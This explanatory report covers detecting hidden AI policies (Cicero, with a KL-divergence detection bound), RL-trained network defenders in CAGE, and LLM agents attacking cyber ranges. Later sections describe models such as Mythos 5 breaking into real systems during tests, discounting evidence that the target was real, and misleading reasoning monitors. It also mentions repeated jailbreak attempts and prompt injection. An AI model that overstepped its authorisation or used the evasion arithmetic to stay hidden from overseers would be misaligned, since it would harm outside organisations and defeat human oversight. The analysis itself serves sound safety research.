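The website told users that it took part in AI research, but not that Cicero was in their game. Bakhtin and colleagues explained that they wanted to find out whether Cicero could pass as human and expected people to treat a known program differently. They told the players afterwards and asked permission to publish their conversations.

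No in-game message suggested that anyone thought Cicero was a program. One player mentioned a suspicion in a chat after a game, but this did not lead others to identify Cicero. Cicero sometimes contradicted its own plans or made other errors. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that these went unnoticed because players had only five minutes to negotiate each turn and people make similar mistakes. A slower game would be a harder test. Usernames were also hidden during games, which made it difficult to connect Cicero's behaviour across games.

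Cicero relied on reinforcement learning for only part of its ability. Its messages came from a language model that had learned from internet text and about 40,000 human games. A separate planning system used reinforcement learning through self-play to estimate how good each position was. To predict how a player would behave, the planner looked for a policy π that maximised

U(π) = u(π) − λ KL(π‖τ).

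Here u is the expected value of the policy, τ is an imitation of human play, and KL measures how far the policy differs from τ. A large λ keeps the predicted policy close to human play, and a small one moves it towards whatever scores best. Cicero used a similar penalty, with a small λ, to choose its own moves.

The penalty also had a strategic purpose. Earlier programs that learned Diplomacy purely by self-play did badly with several human players because they had not learned the customs that human allies expect. Cicero had to behave somewhat like a person to win, so in this game playing well and staying hidden required largely the same behavior. Cicero is therefore weak evidence that a policy could stay hidden in a game where it wins by doing things people don't do.

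### How many actions does an observer need?

Suppose an observer knows how a policy behaves and how an ordinary player behaves. In a given situation, let P₁(x) be the probability that the policy takes action x, and P₂(x) the probability that an ordinary player does. When the observer sees x, the evidence that the player is the policy is

ln(P₁(x)/P₂(x)),

measured in *nats*, the unit of information based on natural logarithms. The number is negative if an ordinary player is more likely to take the action.

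For example, suppose the policy retreats in 14.5% of situations and an ordinary player in 10%. Each retreat adds ln(1.45), or 0.37 nats, and each decision not to retreat subtracts 0.05. If the player really is the policy, the average evidence per action is

d = Σ P₁(x) ln(P₁(x)/P₂(x)) ≈ 0.01.

This average is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the two patterns of behaviour, which Cicero's penalty also uses. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) uses such a divergence to define detectability formally, comparing what an agent observes with and without an attack. If the divergence is zero, no test can do better than guessing.

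The observer adds up the evidence and identifies the player as the policy once the total reaches ln(1/a), where a is the acceptable rate of false alarms. This threshold works because, for an ordinary player, the ratio of the two probabilities for the whole sequence of actions has an average of 1 at every step. The chance that it ever reaches 1/a is then at most a. For the policy, the total rises by d per action on average, so the observer needs about

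n ≈ ln(1/a)/d

actions. With d = 0.01 and a = 0.001, n is 6.908/0.01, or about 691.

A cleverer test could not do much better. Let m be the chance that a test using n actions fails to identify the policy. Applied to n independent actions, a bound that Franzmeyer and colleagues cite becomes

m ln(m/(1 − a)) + (1 − m) ln((1 − m)/a) ≤ nd.

As m approaches zero, the left side approaches ln(1/a), which again gives 691. Accepting a 5% chance of missing the policy reduces this only to about 636.

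#### What the calculation assumes

- The observer knows both patterns of behaviour. AlphaStar's opponents knew how people play but had to work out how AlphaStar did, which takes extra observations.
- Each action adds fresh evidence. If a player never assigns keys to groups of units, the observer learns this once, and seeing it in hundreds of later actions adds little.
- All ordinary players behave alike. A person with an unusual style may look like a program, so the true rate of false alarms can be well above a.
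- The policy stays the same, and the evidence arrives at roughly its average rate. In the example with retreats, the number of actions needed has a standard deviation of about 390, so 691 is only a rough guide.

A few actions can also be much more revealing than the average. If the policy does something once in 100 actions that a person does once in a million, a single occurrence provides 9.2 nats of evidence, more than the 6.9 needed. This may be why recordings of nearly impossible actions were so useful to StarCraft players. The matching numbers of games were another clue, but an observer who looked only at actions within a game would have missed it.

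The expected number of false identifications grows with the number of suspects. With a = 0.001, an observer who tested all 90,000 ranked players in Europe would wrongly identify about 90 people. Lowering a to one in a million would reduce the expected number to 0.09 and only double the number of actions needed, from 691 to 1,382.

Opponents can observe far more behaviour in some games than in others. AlphaStar's final agents averaged between 200 and 260 actions a minute, so 691 actions would take about three minutes. Cicero sent 5,277 messages in 40 games, or about 22 to each opponent per game. Its 82 opponents each played it about three times on average, so a typical opponent received roughly 66 messages. To reach 6.9 nats from messages alone, each would have needed to provide about 0.1 nats, ten times as much as in the example. Opponents could also study Cicero's moves on the board, but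 the small number of messages probably helps explain why so few became suspicious.

Even slight differences add up over a long deployment. Thirty ten-minute games at 200 actions a minute contain 60,000 actions. For the expected evidence to stay below 6.9 nats, d would have to be below about 0.00012. Pinsker's inequality then implies that the policy's probability of taking any particular kind of action could differ from an ordinary player's by at most about 0.8 percentage points on average. A policy could still gain an advantage from rare differences at critical moments, but it would have very little room to try new strategies and learn from the results.

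## How well does deep reinforcement learning work in computer security?

People who defend a computer network have few serious attacks to learn from, see only part of what an intruder does, and face opponents who want them to fail. Defenders trained with reinforcement learning do well in simulators, and some have beaten simple hand-written rules on realistic test networks. But their losses can grow several times larger when the attacker changes. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, know of no working network whose defender learned to respond to attacks this way. Many companies already automate responses with playbooks, which are fixed rules that isolate or wipe a machine when a known warning sign appears.

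### The CAGE competitions

The best-known tests of learned defenders come from the CAGE Challenges. MiniCAGE, the replica of the second challenge, has five user machines, four enterprise machines (including the defender's own) and four operational machines, one of which is the critical server. It has two attackers, "B-line", which heads straight for this server, and "Meander", which tries to take over the whole network on the way there.

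*Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that the winner of the first challenge lost an average of only 8.09 points in 100 steps against the B-line attacker and 4.58 against the Meander attacker. According to *Beyond CAGE* (2022), the winner's designers trained one policy against each attacker and a third to choose between them. This suits a competition with two known attackers, but the third policy has no suitable policy to choose when a new kind of attacker appears.

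The second challenge attracted a wider range of entries, some of which did not use deep reinforcement learning. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* concludes that layered designs of this kind were the most capable. The organisers' own learned defender also clearly beat a rule-based one, but the rule-based defender was a weak baseline because it could only restore machines and was penalised each time it did.

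### Eleven weaknesses in 66 papers

McFadden and colleagues examined how well researchers in this field design and report their experiments. They found 1,603 papers and kept 66 from 2018 to 2025 that had appeared at a leading venue or averaged more than ten citations a year. Two reviewers independently checked each paper for 11 "pitfalls". They agreed on 81.5% of their judgements and settled the rest by discussion, choosing the milder verdict when the evidence was ambiguous.

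Every paper had at least two pitfalls, and the average was 5.8. The table shows how many of the 66 papers had each one.

| Stage | Pitfall | Clearly present | Partly present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modelling | Incomplete description of the task | 4 | 35 |
| | Incorrect model of the task | 17 | 6 |
| | No remedy for hidden information | 20 | 20 |
| Training | Missing training settings | 21 | 24 |
| | No analysis of differences between training runs | 38 | 6 |
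| | No evidence that learning had levelled off | 28 | 19 |
| Evaluation | No case for using deep reinforcement learning | 8 | 21 |
| | No proof that the learned policy caused the gains | 15 | 18 |
| | Oversimplified environment | 12 | 15 |
| Deployment | Unrealistic assumptions | 10 | 9 |
| | No remedy for change over time | 23 | 13 |

The average of 5.8 includes partial cases. The clear cases alone add up to 196, or about three per paper.

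Some of these pitfalls, such as omitting training settings, make a result hard to check without making the policy any worse. Others directly affect whether a policy would work in practice. Including partial cases, 60.6% of the papers did not deal properly with hidden information, 54.5% did not deal properly with change over time, and 40.9% used oversimplified environments. Eight papers acknowledged the problem of hidden information but did nothing about it.

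Only seven of the review's 66 papers were about autonomous network defence. The two largest groups, with 15 papers each, covered intrusion detection and the creation of inputs that fool detectors. The review also excluded work on teams of agents. Its percentages therefore describe how research is done across a broad field and do not measure how often network defenders trained with deep reinforcement learning fail.

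### Changing who moves first

McFadden and colleagues also ran experiments to measure how much such problems matter. In MiniCAGE, the defender normally moves before the attacker at each step. The researchers trained defenders under different orders of play and tested each one under every order. A perfect score is zero.

| Order in training | Test: defender first | Test: attacker first | Test: random order |
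|---|---|---|---|
| Defender first | −17.2 | −72.7 | −45.5 |
| Attacker first | −21.0 | −15.8 | −18.3 |
| Random | −19.9 | −28.4 | −24.6 |

A defender that had always moved first in training did more than four times as badly when the attacker moved first. Another defender, trained with the attacker moving first, scored −15.8, so the new order was not harder in itself. The first defender's policy had come to depend on the simulator's turn order, but attackers and defenders in a real network don't take turns.

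Training with a random move order reduced the defender's loss from 72.7 to 28.4 when the attacker moved first. A defender trained only with the attacker moving first did even better in that test. It also did better when the move order was random, scoring −18.3 against −24.6 for the defender trained on random order, and the 95% confidence intervals for these two scores do not overlap. Training on one well-chosen condition therefore worked better here than training on a mixture, even when the test used the same mixture.

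### Changing the attacker

The second experiment kept the order of play fixed and changed the attacker.

| Attacker in training | Test: B-line | Test: Meander | Test: both |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-line | −19.0 | −104.1 | −61.4 |
| Meander | −79.0 | −61.0 | −70.2 |
| Both | −40.2 | −79.2 | −60.2 |

The defender trained against B-line scored 85 points lower against Meander than against B-line, partly because Meander is harder to stop. Even the defender trained against Meander scored only −61.0 against it. About 42 of the 85 points therefore reflect the harder opponent, and the other 43 reflect the lack of training against it.

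A defender trained against both attackers did better than one that had never trained against the attacker in the test. Its loss was 79.2 instead of 104.1 against Meander, and 40.2 instead of 79.0 against B-line. But it did worse against each attacker than a defender trained only against that attacker, which had a loss of 19.0 in the case of B-line.

McFadden and colleagues conclude that the defender trained against both attackers also did best in the test with both. Its average score was the highest, but the confidence intervals of all three defenders overlap, so this comparison does not show that mixed training helped. Mixed training did not improve the worst score either, which was −79.2 for the mixed defender and −79.0 for the Meander specialist. If all three defenders had the same amount of training, the mixed one had less practice against each attacker, and longer training might have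 improved it.

### Easy and hard targets in web security

A third experiment used a program that looks for a common type of flaw in websites. After training on both protected and unprotected flaws, it found 88.5% of the unprotected flaws in the test but only 41.1% of the protected ones. A version trained only on unprotected flaws found 88.7% of the unprotected flaws and 29.8% of the protected ones.

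The two versions looked equally good when tested on unprotected flaws. On protected flaws, the version that had practiced with them did better, which suggests that this practice helps, although the confidence intervals overlap slightly and the benchmark has only ten test cases. Both versions still missed most of the protected flaws, so the practice solved only a small part of the problem.

### What a score in the fourth challenge measures

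In CAGE Challenge 4, a team of five agents defends a larger network for 500 steps. Rice and colleagues examined the two learned defenders from this challenge whose code and trained policies are public. In their main reproduction, KEEP scored about −191 and H-MARL Expert about −131, both close to the published results. A defender that does nothing scores −6,593, so both had clearly learned to defend the network from the standard attacker.

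Rice and colleagues then altered the attacker by hand to create Wrecker, which has the same actions as the standard attacker but takes control of machines faster and spends more of its time using them to do damage. In matched tests, KEEP's score fell from −187 to −1,116 and H-MARL Expert's from −136 to −843, about six times the original loss in each case.

Some of this increase was unavoidable, because Wrecker does more harm with each machine it controls. But the paper's figures imply that a hand-written rule scored about −275 against Wrecker, so a far better defence was possible. The rule had a large advantage because it could see exactly which machines the attacker controlled, whereas KEEP had to work this out from unreliable alerts. Against the standard attacker, only 45.6% of the machines KEEP restored had an intruder just before the restoration finished. That is still much better than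 choosing at random, since on average 18.9% of the machines it could restore had an intruder.

The scores themselves are also less informative than they look:

- The simulator charges one point for every order to restore a machine, a cost missing from the challenge's published reward tables. It charges even when it ignores the order because the agent is still busy with an earlier action. Restoration charges account for 40.3 of the 50.9 points between the two defenders.
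- KEEP chooses its actions partly at random, so its average over 100 games has a standard error of about 6.3 points. Only 4.65 points separated the top two entries in the competition. If their scores varied as much as KEEP's, 100 games were too few to tell which was better.
- KEEP scored −187 when it chose actions at random according to its policy's probabilities, but −552 when it always took the most probable action. Published results often do not specify which method the researchers used.
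- Rice and colleagues corrected some errors in KEEP's training program and trained it from scratch three times. The results were −317, −219 and −190. A team that trained it only once could have concluded either that the method matched its published score or that it fell well short.

### From a simulator to a network of real software

An *emulated* network runs real software on virtual machines, usually with scripted users and attackers. It is slower than a simulator but much closer to a working network. *FOE-Dreamer* (Du and Kiekintveld, 2026) describes an early test from 2021 that used policies trained in CybORG, the simulator behind the CAGE Challenges. It reports that the policies succeeded only 66% of the time on the matching emulated network.

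In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) trained defenders for 2 million steps in a simulator, then tested them without further training on a network of 37 virtual machines at the Swedish Defence Research Agency. The earlier tests they found on realistic networks had all used fewer than ten machines. An automated attack tool tried to take over the network in 134 two-hour episodes.

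The defender could shut a machine down or cut it off from other parts of the network. At every step it received a penalty for each machine the attacker controlled and each machine it had disabled. One learned defender trained with perfect alerts, and the other with a 1% rate of false alerts and a 1% rate of missed ones. The rule-based defender acted against every machine that produced an alert.

The table shows average costs when simulated employees were also using the network. Lower is better. The "exploratory" attacker spread widely, while the "guided" one headed for the payroll server.

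| Defender | Exploratory attacker | Guided attacker |
|---|---|---|
| People | 2,875 | 2,956 |
| Learned, trained with imperfect alerts | 8,597 | 5,812 |
| Does nothing | 10,875 | 2,883 |
| Hand-written rule | 12,157 | 9,525 |
| Learned, trained with perfect alerts | 14,270 | 13,205 |

The policy trained with imperfect alerts transferred well enough to beat the rule against both attackers, with or without simulated employees. The policy trained with perfect alerts did worse than the rule in all four conditions. It was very good at stopping the attacker, but it shut down or isolated too much of the network.

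Against the guided attacker, however, doing nothing lost half as many points as using the better learned defender. False alerts explain most of this difference. The defender checked for alerts every 30 seconds, or 240 times per episode, and lost 5 points at each check for every employee's computer that was shut down. Shutting one down at the start of an episode therefore led to a penalty of 1,200 points, and three such mistakes lost more points than doing nothing against the guided attacker.

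With employees present, the false-alert rate was about 3.3% per check for each type of attack the defender watched for, more than three times the rate in training. That is about eight false alerts per type over 240 checks. Training with a more realistic rate might have improved the result considerably, but nobody has tested this.

The better of the two learned defenders had an average cost of about 6,350 across the four conditions, weighted equally, compared with 6,920 for doing nothing. This 8% advantage is small given how much results varied between episodes. The five human participants did far better than any program against the exploratory attacker, and about as well as doing nothing against the guided one. They all had experience reading security logs and were much better than the programs at ignoring false alarms, but five people are too few for a precise estimate.

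### Training on the emulated network itself

Du and Kiekintveld trained their defender, FOE-Dreamer, directly on an emulated network of eight machines, so they didn't have to move it there from a simulator. FOE-Dreamer learns a model of the network from experience and practices mostly inside that model. It also learns to predict the attacker's next action. One of the two scripted attackers leaves a machine at the first sign of a trap, and the other continues if the target is valuable enough.

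After three days of training, FOE-Dreamer lost an average of 48 points against the cautious attacker and 38 against the bold one. A hand-written rule based on standard practice lost 138 and 88. Two conventional deep reinforcement learning methods also beat the rule on average, though by less, losing 102 and 118 points against the cautious attacker.

During the three days of training, eight copies of the network ran at once and each episode lasted about eight minutes, which allows up to about 4,100 episodes, or 24 days of continuous attack. Few companies could expose their own networks to that much attack, and none would want to. Training also used a record of the attacker's actual actions, which a company under attack would not have. A simpler version without this record lost 78 and 58 points and still beat the rule, so the record was not essential.

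FOE-Dreamer is good evidence that learning from a model can make training on real software practical. Du and Kiekintveld tested it only on the network and attackers used in training, so their results don't show whether it transfers to a working company network or to unfamiliar attackers.

### Would better experiments solve the problem?

Some researchers think many of these failures come from correctable flaws in the design of tasks and experiments. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 25 specialists from universities, industry and government. It argues that turning the defence of a real network into a suitable learning task is a bigger obstacle than the learning algorithms.

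They divide the sim-to-real gap into two parts. The *virtualisation gap* is the difference between the simulated network, users and attackers and the real ones. The *modelling gap* comes from how the designers represent the task, including what the agent observes, which actions it has, how it is rewarded and how time passes. This second gap would remain even if the simulator copied a company's network perfectly. The low false-alert rate in Nyberg and colleagues' simulator is part of the virtualisation gap, and the fixed order of play in MiniCAGE is part of the modelling gap.

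Two experiments reported better results without a new learning algorithm. In one, adding imperfect alerts to training cut the learned defender's costs by 40% against an exploratory attacker and 56% against a guided one. In the other, a web-security test, McFadden and colleagues found that the agent's observations made different situations look identical. Changing the observations to distinguish those situations raised the share of flaws the agent found from 75.2% to 85.3%, although the confidence intervals overlap widely.

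Better practice can also reveal that a good result comes from a fault in the experiment. In some of Nyberg and colleagues' early runs, the attack tool was malfunctioning, but the team thought their defenders were blocking it. They discovered the fault only when they tested a defender that did nothing. In another early version, cutting a machine off from the network also stopped its alerts from reaching the defender, so the defender could no longer see an intruder there. The simulated employees could also switch machines back on after the defender had shut them down.

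The workshop report is mainly expert opinion, and four of its authors also worked on the review of 66 papers, so the two are not fully independent. Good practice also cannot supply information a defender lacks, such as evidence of a stolen password that nobody has used yet.

The attackers in these network-defence experiments were also much less challenging than a determined person would be. The attackers in the FOE-Dreamer and CAGE tests followed scripts, and Nyberg and colleagues' attack tool used two fixed configurations. Rice and colleagues set Wrecker's behaviour by hand, without searching for the most damaging attack, so those two defenders could do even worse than the sixfold loss. McFadden and colleagues recommend training attackers and defenders against each other, then testing the defender against strategies it has never faced. In Go, that kind of training stopped familiar attacks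 but left the program vulnerable to new ones.

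## Do agents built on large language models escape these problems?

Agents built on large language models escape some of these problems. They need little or no practice on a new target, and in 2026 they broke into realistic test networks they had never seen. But in several accidents during testing that year, such agents failed to act on evidence that their surroundings were real. Much less is known about how they perform against opponents who study them.

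### Starting from a pretrained model

A large language model is a neural network first trained to predict the next piece of text, or *token*, in an enormous collection of documents. This stage is called *pretraining*. Developers then usually train the model further with reinforcement learning, for example by rewarding it when a program it writes passes tests. To make an agent, they connect the model to tools, such as one that runs commands on a computer.

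The training loop is the same as in MiniCAGE, the simulated network described earlier, but the observations, actions and policy are different. The agent observes all the text so far, including its instructions, its own written reasoning and the result of each command. An action is the next token, and a series of tokens can form a command. The policy is the language model, which has learned a great deal about software and networks before it receives its first reward.

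This makes exploration far easier. If pretraining teaches a model to make each of 20 two-way choices correctly 90% of the time, it gets all 20 right in about 12% of attempts (0.9²⁰), compared with about one in a million for random play. Reinforcement learning then has a success to learn from about once every eight attempts.

A common training objective rewards success but penalises the policy π for moving too far from the pretrained model π₀:

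E[R] − β KL(π‖π₀).

Here R is the reward, β sets the strength of the penalty, and KL is the same measure of difference that Cicero's planner used. Suppose R is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the pretrained model succeeds at a task with probability p. The policy that maximises the objective succeeds with probability

p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

With β = 0.1, a task that the pretrained model completes once in 1,000 attempts rises to a 96% success rate. A task it completes once in a billion attempts rises only to about 0.002%, and even that is unlikely in practice because the model would probably never succeed during training and so would have no success to learn from. In this simple case, reinforcement learning makes the model much more reliable at tasks it could already occasionally do, but adds almost no new abilities.

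Real training is less restricted. Developers can weaken the penalty or start with easier tasks, and practice on one task can change how the network handles others. AlphaStar was also trained in two stages, but the first used records of only one game, StarCraft II.

A language-model agent can also change its approach during an attempt. If a command fails, the model reads the error message before choosing its next action. Its weights stay the same, so it adapts without retraining, as a policy with memory can. Because of pretraining, the model has far more alternatives to try than a policy trained on only one game.

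### Which causes of failure does this ease?

Pretraining helps most with data scarcity. A model trained on manuals and security research doesn't have to learn by trial and error what a password is for.

Agents built on large language models should also be less brittle, because their training text describes the same things in many different ways and they can test a doubtful assumption before relying on it. But an agent's behaviour depends on all the text in its context, including its own earlier mistakes.

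When software changes, an agent built on a large language model can read the new documentation, whereas OpenAI Five had to play new games to adapt to changes. The model's built-in knowledge still becomes outdated, and documentation doesn't cover an attacker's new methods.

Pretraining helps least against adaptive opponents. A released model normally keeps the same weights until its developer updates it, so an opponent who finds a weakness can keep exploiting it.

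### Networks and software the models had not practised on

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on *cyber ranges*, simulated company networks built for attack exercises. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range with weak defences. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a much harder range, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reports that this range took five months to build and followed many recommended defensive practices. The table compares three OpenAI models on it.

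| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models solved Zero Energy the first time AISI used it, so they could not have practised on that network. By contrast, McFadden and colleagues' defenders did badly even when only the attacker changed. The two Astra models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. This is good evidence that a pretrained model can work out what to do in an unfamiliar environment.

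Twelve successes out of 12 are compatible with a failure rate of up to 22%, by the formula used for the X-62A flights. They also come from a single network, so they are little evidence of how much success would vary between networks. An attacker would probably accept a 22% failure rate, but it would be too high for many other uses.

Zero Energy had no human defence team, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). AISI had noted that its earlier ranges also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI calls the Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models' new behaviour suggests they can do more than the test measured. That is reasonable for unmonitored networks. On a monitored network, staff who noticed the intrusion during those 15 hours could have cut off machines or changed passwords, and the test does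 not show how the models would have responded.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security testing company Irregular, measured how well models find previously unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeding on 63% of easy challenges, 30% of medium ones and 39% of hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17%. Neither model solved a challenge in the top "elite" category. The difficulty labels seem to be a poor guide to how difficult the challenges are for models, since GPT-6 Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones.

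These agents are well suited to finding software flaws because software does not change its behaviour to avoid inspection, the agent can often check a suspected flaw at once, and a wrong guess usually wastes only computing time. Developers are already fixing flaws at an unusual rate. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, received more than a thousand security fixes in a single month. Richard Horne, who heads Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. The kernel figure covers all security fixes, not only those for flaws found by AI.

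### Attacks on real organisations

Evidence that attacks were increasing came later than evidence that more flaws were being found. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates in September 2026, without a comparable rise in attacks. On 24 November, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) adds that the security company CrowdStrike is tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents.

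In one such attack, on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the agent needed only rudimentary instructions to find and exploit a flaw within 90 minutes. In another case, attackers stole thousands of login details in under six hours, using an AI system that dealt with technical problems without a human operator (SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026)). But the attackers had broken into their target's systems before they assembled the AI system, and they gave it prepared instructions for much of the work. The second case is therefore weaker evidence that an agent can find its own way through an unfamiliar network.

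The NCSC found that attackers were using known weaknesses, and that good security practice could have prevented "nearly everything" it had seen. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers' AI tools worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. The tools were also noisy and therefore easy to detect, although the NCSC warned that future ones might be quieter. The rise in attacks is good evidence that agents make familiar methods cheaper and faster, but it does little to show that they can defeat a careful defender.

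Good practice may stop nearly all of the attacks seen so far but not an attacker with a stronger model, so the NCSC's reassurance may not last. Many of the attackers it described used cheap, openly available models. GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards switched off, broke into Zero Energy every time, even though Zero Energy followed many good practices.

Attackers can also succeed with agents that fail most of the time. If an agent has a 5% chance of breaking into any one company and its attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 100 companies has a 99.4% chance of getting into at least one. A defensive agent that stops 95% of attacks would let through five in every 100 on average, and might also disrupt ordinary work with false alarms. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, has warned that autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. That language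 models succeed in attacks does not show that they have solved the problems narrow learned defenders face.

### When a simulated exercise turned out to be real

Several companies found in 2026 that their models had entered real organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a detailed assessment of four such incidents in September. In each one, a model had to retrieve secret information from a fictional company. It was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The models were running without the safeguards that normally block such activity.

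In the earlier notation, E_use looked much like E_train, but the models' actions could now harm real people and companies. The models' technical skills transferred well, but their judgement about whether to use those skills failed.

#### How Mythos 5 treated the evidence

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 released malicious software to the public and gained access to a security company's database. Anthropic later showed each tool result from that run to separate copies of the model, without the preceding text. The copies judged 79% of the results to be likely signs of a real system. During the run, Mythos 5 clearly recognised such signs at only about 1% of its actions. At 72% of them it attributed the evidence to the simulation, and at 27% it did not address whether the system was real.

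Those figures overstate the contrast somewhat, because Anthropic asked the separate copies directly, whereas Mythos 5 had to raise the subject itself. So Anthropic also paused the recorded run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after Mythos 5 had settled on its plan, it acknowledged that they might in about 88% of its answers. By action 250 of roughly 1,880, the figure had dropped to about 15%, and it was near zero when the model released the malicious software. It rose again to about 40% after software condensed the record. The drop is good evidence that the accumulated text affected how the model interpreted its situation.

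The initial assumption was reasonable, since almost all such exercises are simulated. Suppose one in 10,000 is accidentally real, and each of several independent observations is 100 times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. The probability that the exercise is real is then only 1% after one observation, 50% after two, and 99% after three. A very realistic simulation would produce many of the same signs, so some observations deserve much less weight. But the probability should generally rise as evidence accumulates, and Mythos 5's answers moved in the opposite direction.

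#### Recognition did not always change behaviour

Anthropic also replayed parts of the run with altered evidence. At one point, shortly before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, adding clearer signs of a real system made the model write that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%. It still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of replays, much as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet stopped the original plan every time. Even then, the model looked for a simulated way to carry out the plan in 22% of replays.

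Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the last thing it read was a reminder of which systems the exercise covered. It stopped in only 40% when three of its own turns came after the reminder, and never without a reminder. The model's previous actions were part of what it observed, and they seem to have made it more likely to continue.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise, partly because it shared a name with the fictional company. The model was much less likely to continue when it had additional clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An internal research model tested whether the internet was real and at first reached the wrong conclusion. It stopped when it realised its mistake, but in most replays it continued.

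Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, then concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. The later conclusion fits the replays better, because if Mythos 5 had only failed to notice that its environment had changed, better evidence should have changed its actions as well as its statements.

One possible explanation is goal misgeneralisation, as seen in CoinRun. In an isolated exercise, "get the secret by any available route" and "get the secret without harming outsiders" can earn the same reward, so training may not favour the second. Anthropic had never tested its models on a security exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and could not be solved within the permitted systems. But it did not find a single root cause in training, so this explanation remains unproven.

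#### Other companies' incidents

Meta confirmed a similar case in August. Gold reports in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* that the model was Muse Spark and that Irregular, the testing company, had accidentally given it internet access. According to CTV News, the model then exploited a flaw in another organisation's service. Google's models also reached real systems during security tests that summer. Martin notes that most of the incidents involving models from Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI used basic methods, so they are better evidence about the models' judgement than about exceptional hacking skill.

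Not all of the cases involved a mistaken belief that the internet was unavailable. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) recounts OpenAI's disclosure in July that several of its models broke out of an isolated test environment. In a separate AISI test, the testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and it still took unauthorised actions (Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026)). Correctly isolating the tests would have prevented Anthropic's four incidents, but would not by itself make a model act safely when it has legitimate internet access.

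### What did reinforcement learning contribute?

Researchers cannot tell from a finished model's results how much is due to pretraining and how much to reinforcement learning. GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy and GPT-5.6 Sol did not, but the difference could come from either training stage, the tools each model had, or the time each had to work.

A cleaner comparison would test the same model before and after reinforcement learning, with many attempts at tasks unlike those in training. Suppose the pretrained model solves a task in 1% of attempts and the later version solves it in 60%. The pretrained model would have an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 200 attempts, so reinforcement learning would have made the model far more useful without giving it an entirely new ability. If the pretrained model never succeeded in a million attempts, there would be much stronger evidence that reinforcement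 learning had added a new ability.

In the experiment that Gazi and colleagues cite, the language model beat conventional agents without further training, so some abilities clearly do not need reinforcement learning. But because the tasks were much simpler than breaking into a network, the experiment does not show how much of the Astra models' success came from pretraining.

Anthropic provides more direct evidence about biased reasoning. It found examples in records of its reinforcement learning, but they did not become more common as training went on. When it added more training environments designed to encourage good conduct, biased reasoning became less common in a test not used in training. At least some effects of reinforcement learning therefore carry over to new situations.

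How far these problems carry over to language-model agents is less certain. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time, and only after stating that the environment was simulated. This time they were right, so the test cannot show what they would have done on the real internet. The newer models also differ from Mythos 5 in more than one way, and Anthropic only suggests that changes to reinforcement learning explain the improvement.

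It is unclear whether reinforcement learning gives language models general skills or mostly makes them better at tasks like those they were trained on. The answer may differ between skills. For example, checking whether a program works is useful in almost any software task, while a trick for one kind of security exercise may be useless or even harmful elsewhere.

### Opponents who learn from each attempt

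Cicero's success in Diplomacy is weak evidence of how a language model trained with reinforcement learning would do against people trying to exploit it. Only Cicero's planner was trained with reinforcement learning, and its opponents did not know they were playing against a program.

People who try to get around a model's safeguards are closer to such opponents. Johnson quotes Eric Loui of CrowdStrike as saying that the safeguards of older open models are easy to overcome, and that an attacker who fails can start a new session and "try, try again". If a model refuses a harmful request 95% of the time and its responses are independent, someone who asks 60 times has a 95% chance of getting at least one answer. The attacker can also learn from each refusal, while a model without memory between sessions starts afresh.

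An open model also gives attackers a frozen copy to practise against in private, as KataGo's attackers had. A company that used such a model to defend its network could face attackers who had already tested thousands of approaches on the same model. Developers who keep a model on their own servers can watch for repeated attempts and update it, but they have to recognise the attempts first.

Language models also read text that an opponent may have written. An attacker can hide instructions in an email or a file for the agent to follow, which researchers call *prompt injection*. A MiniCAGE defender receives only 78 numbers, so an attacker has far fewer ways to influence it. Misleading text can also affect a model that supervises the agent. In Anthropic's tests, monitors that read a model's reasoning missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning persuaded them that the environment was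 simulated. Mythos 5 had not written its reasoning for the monitors, and an opponent who knew how they worked could write something more persuasive.
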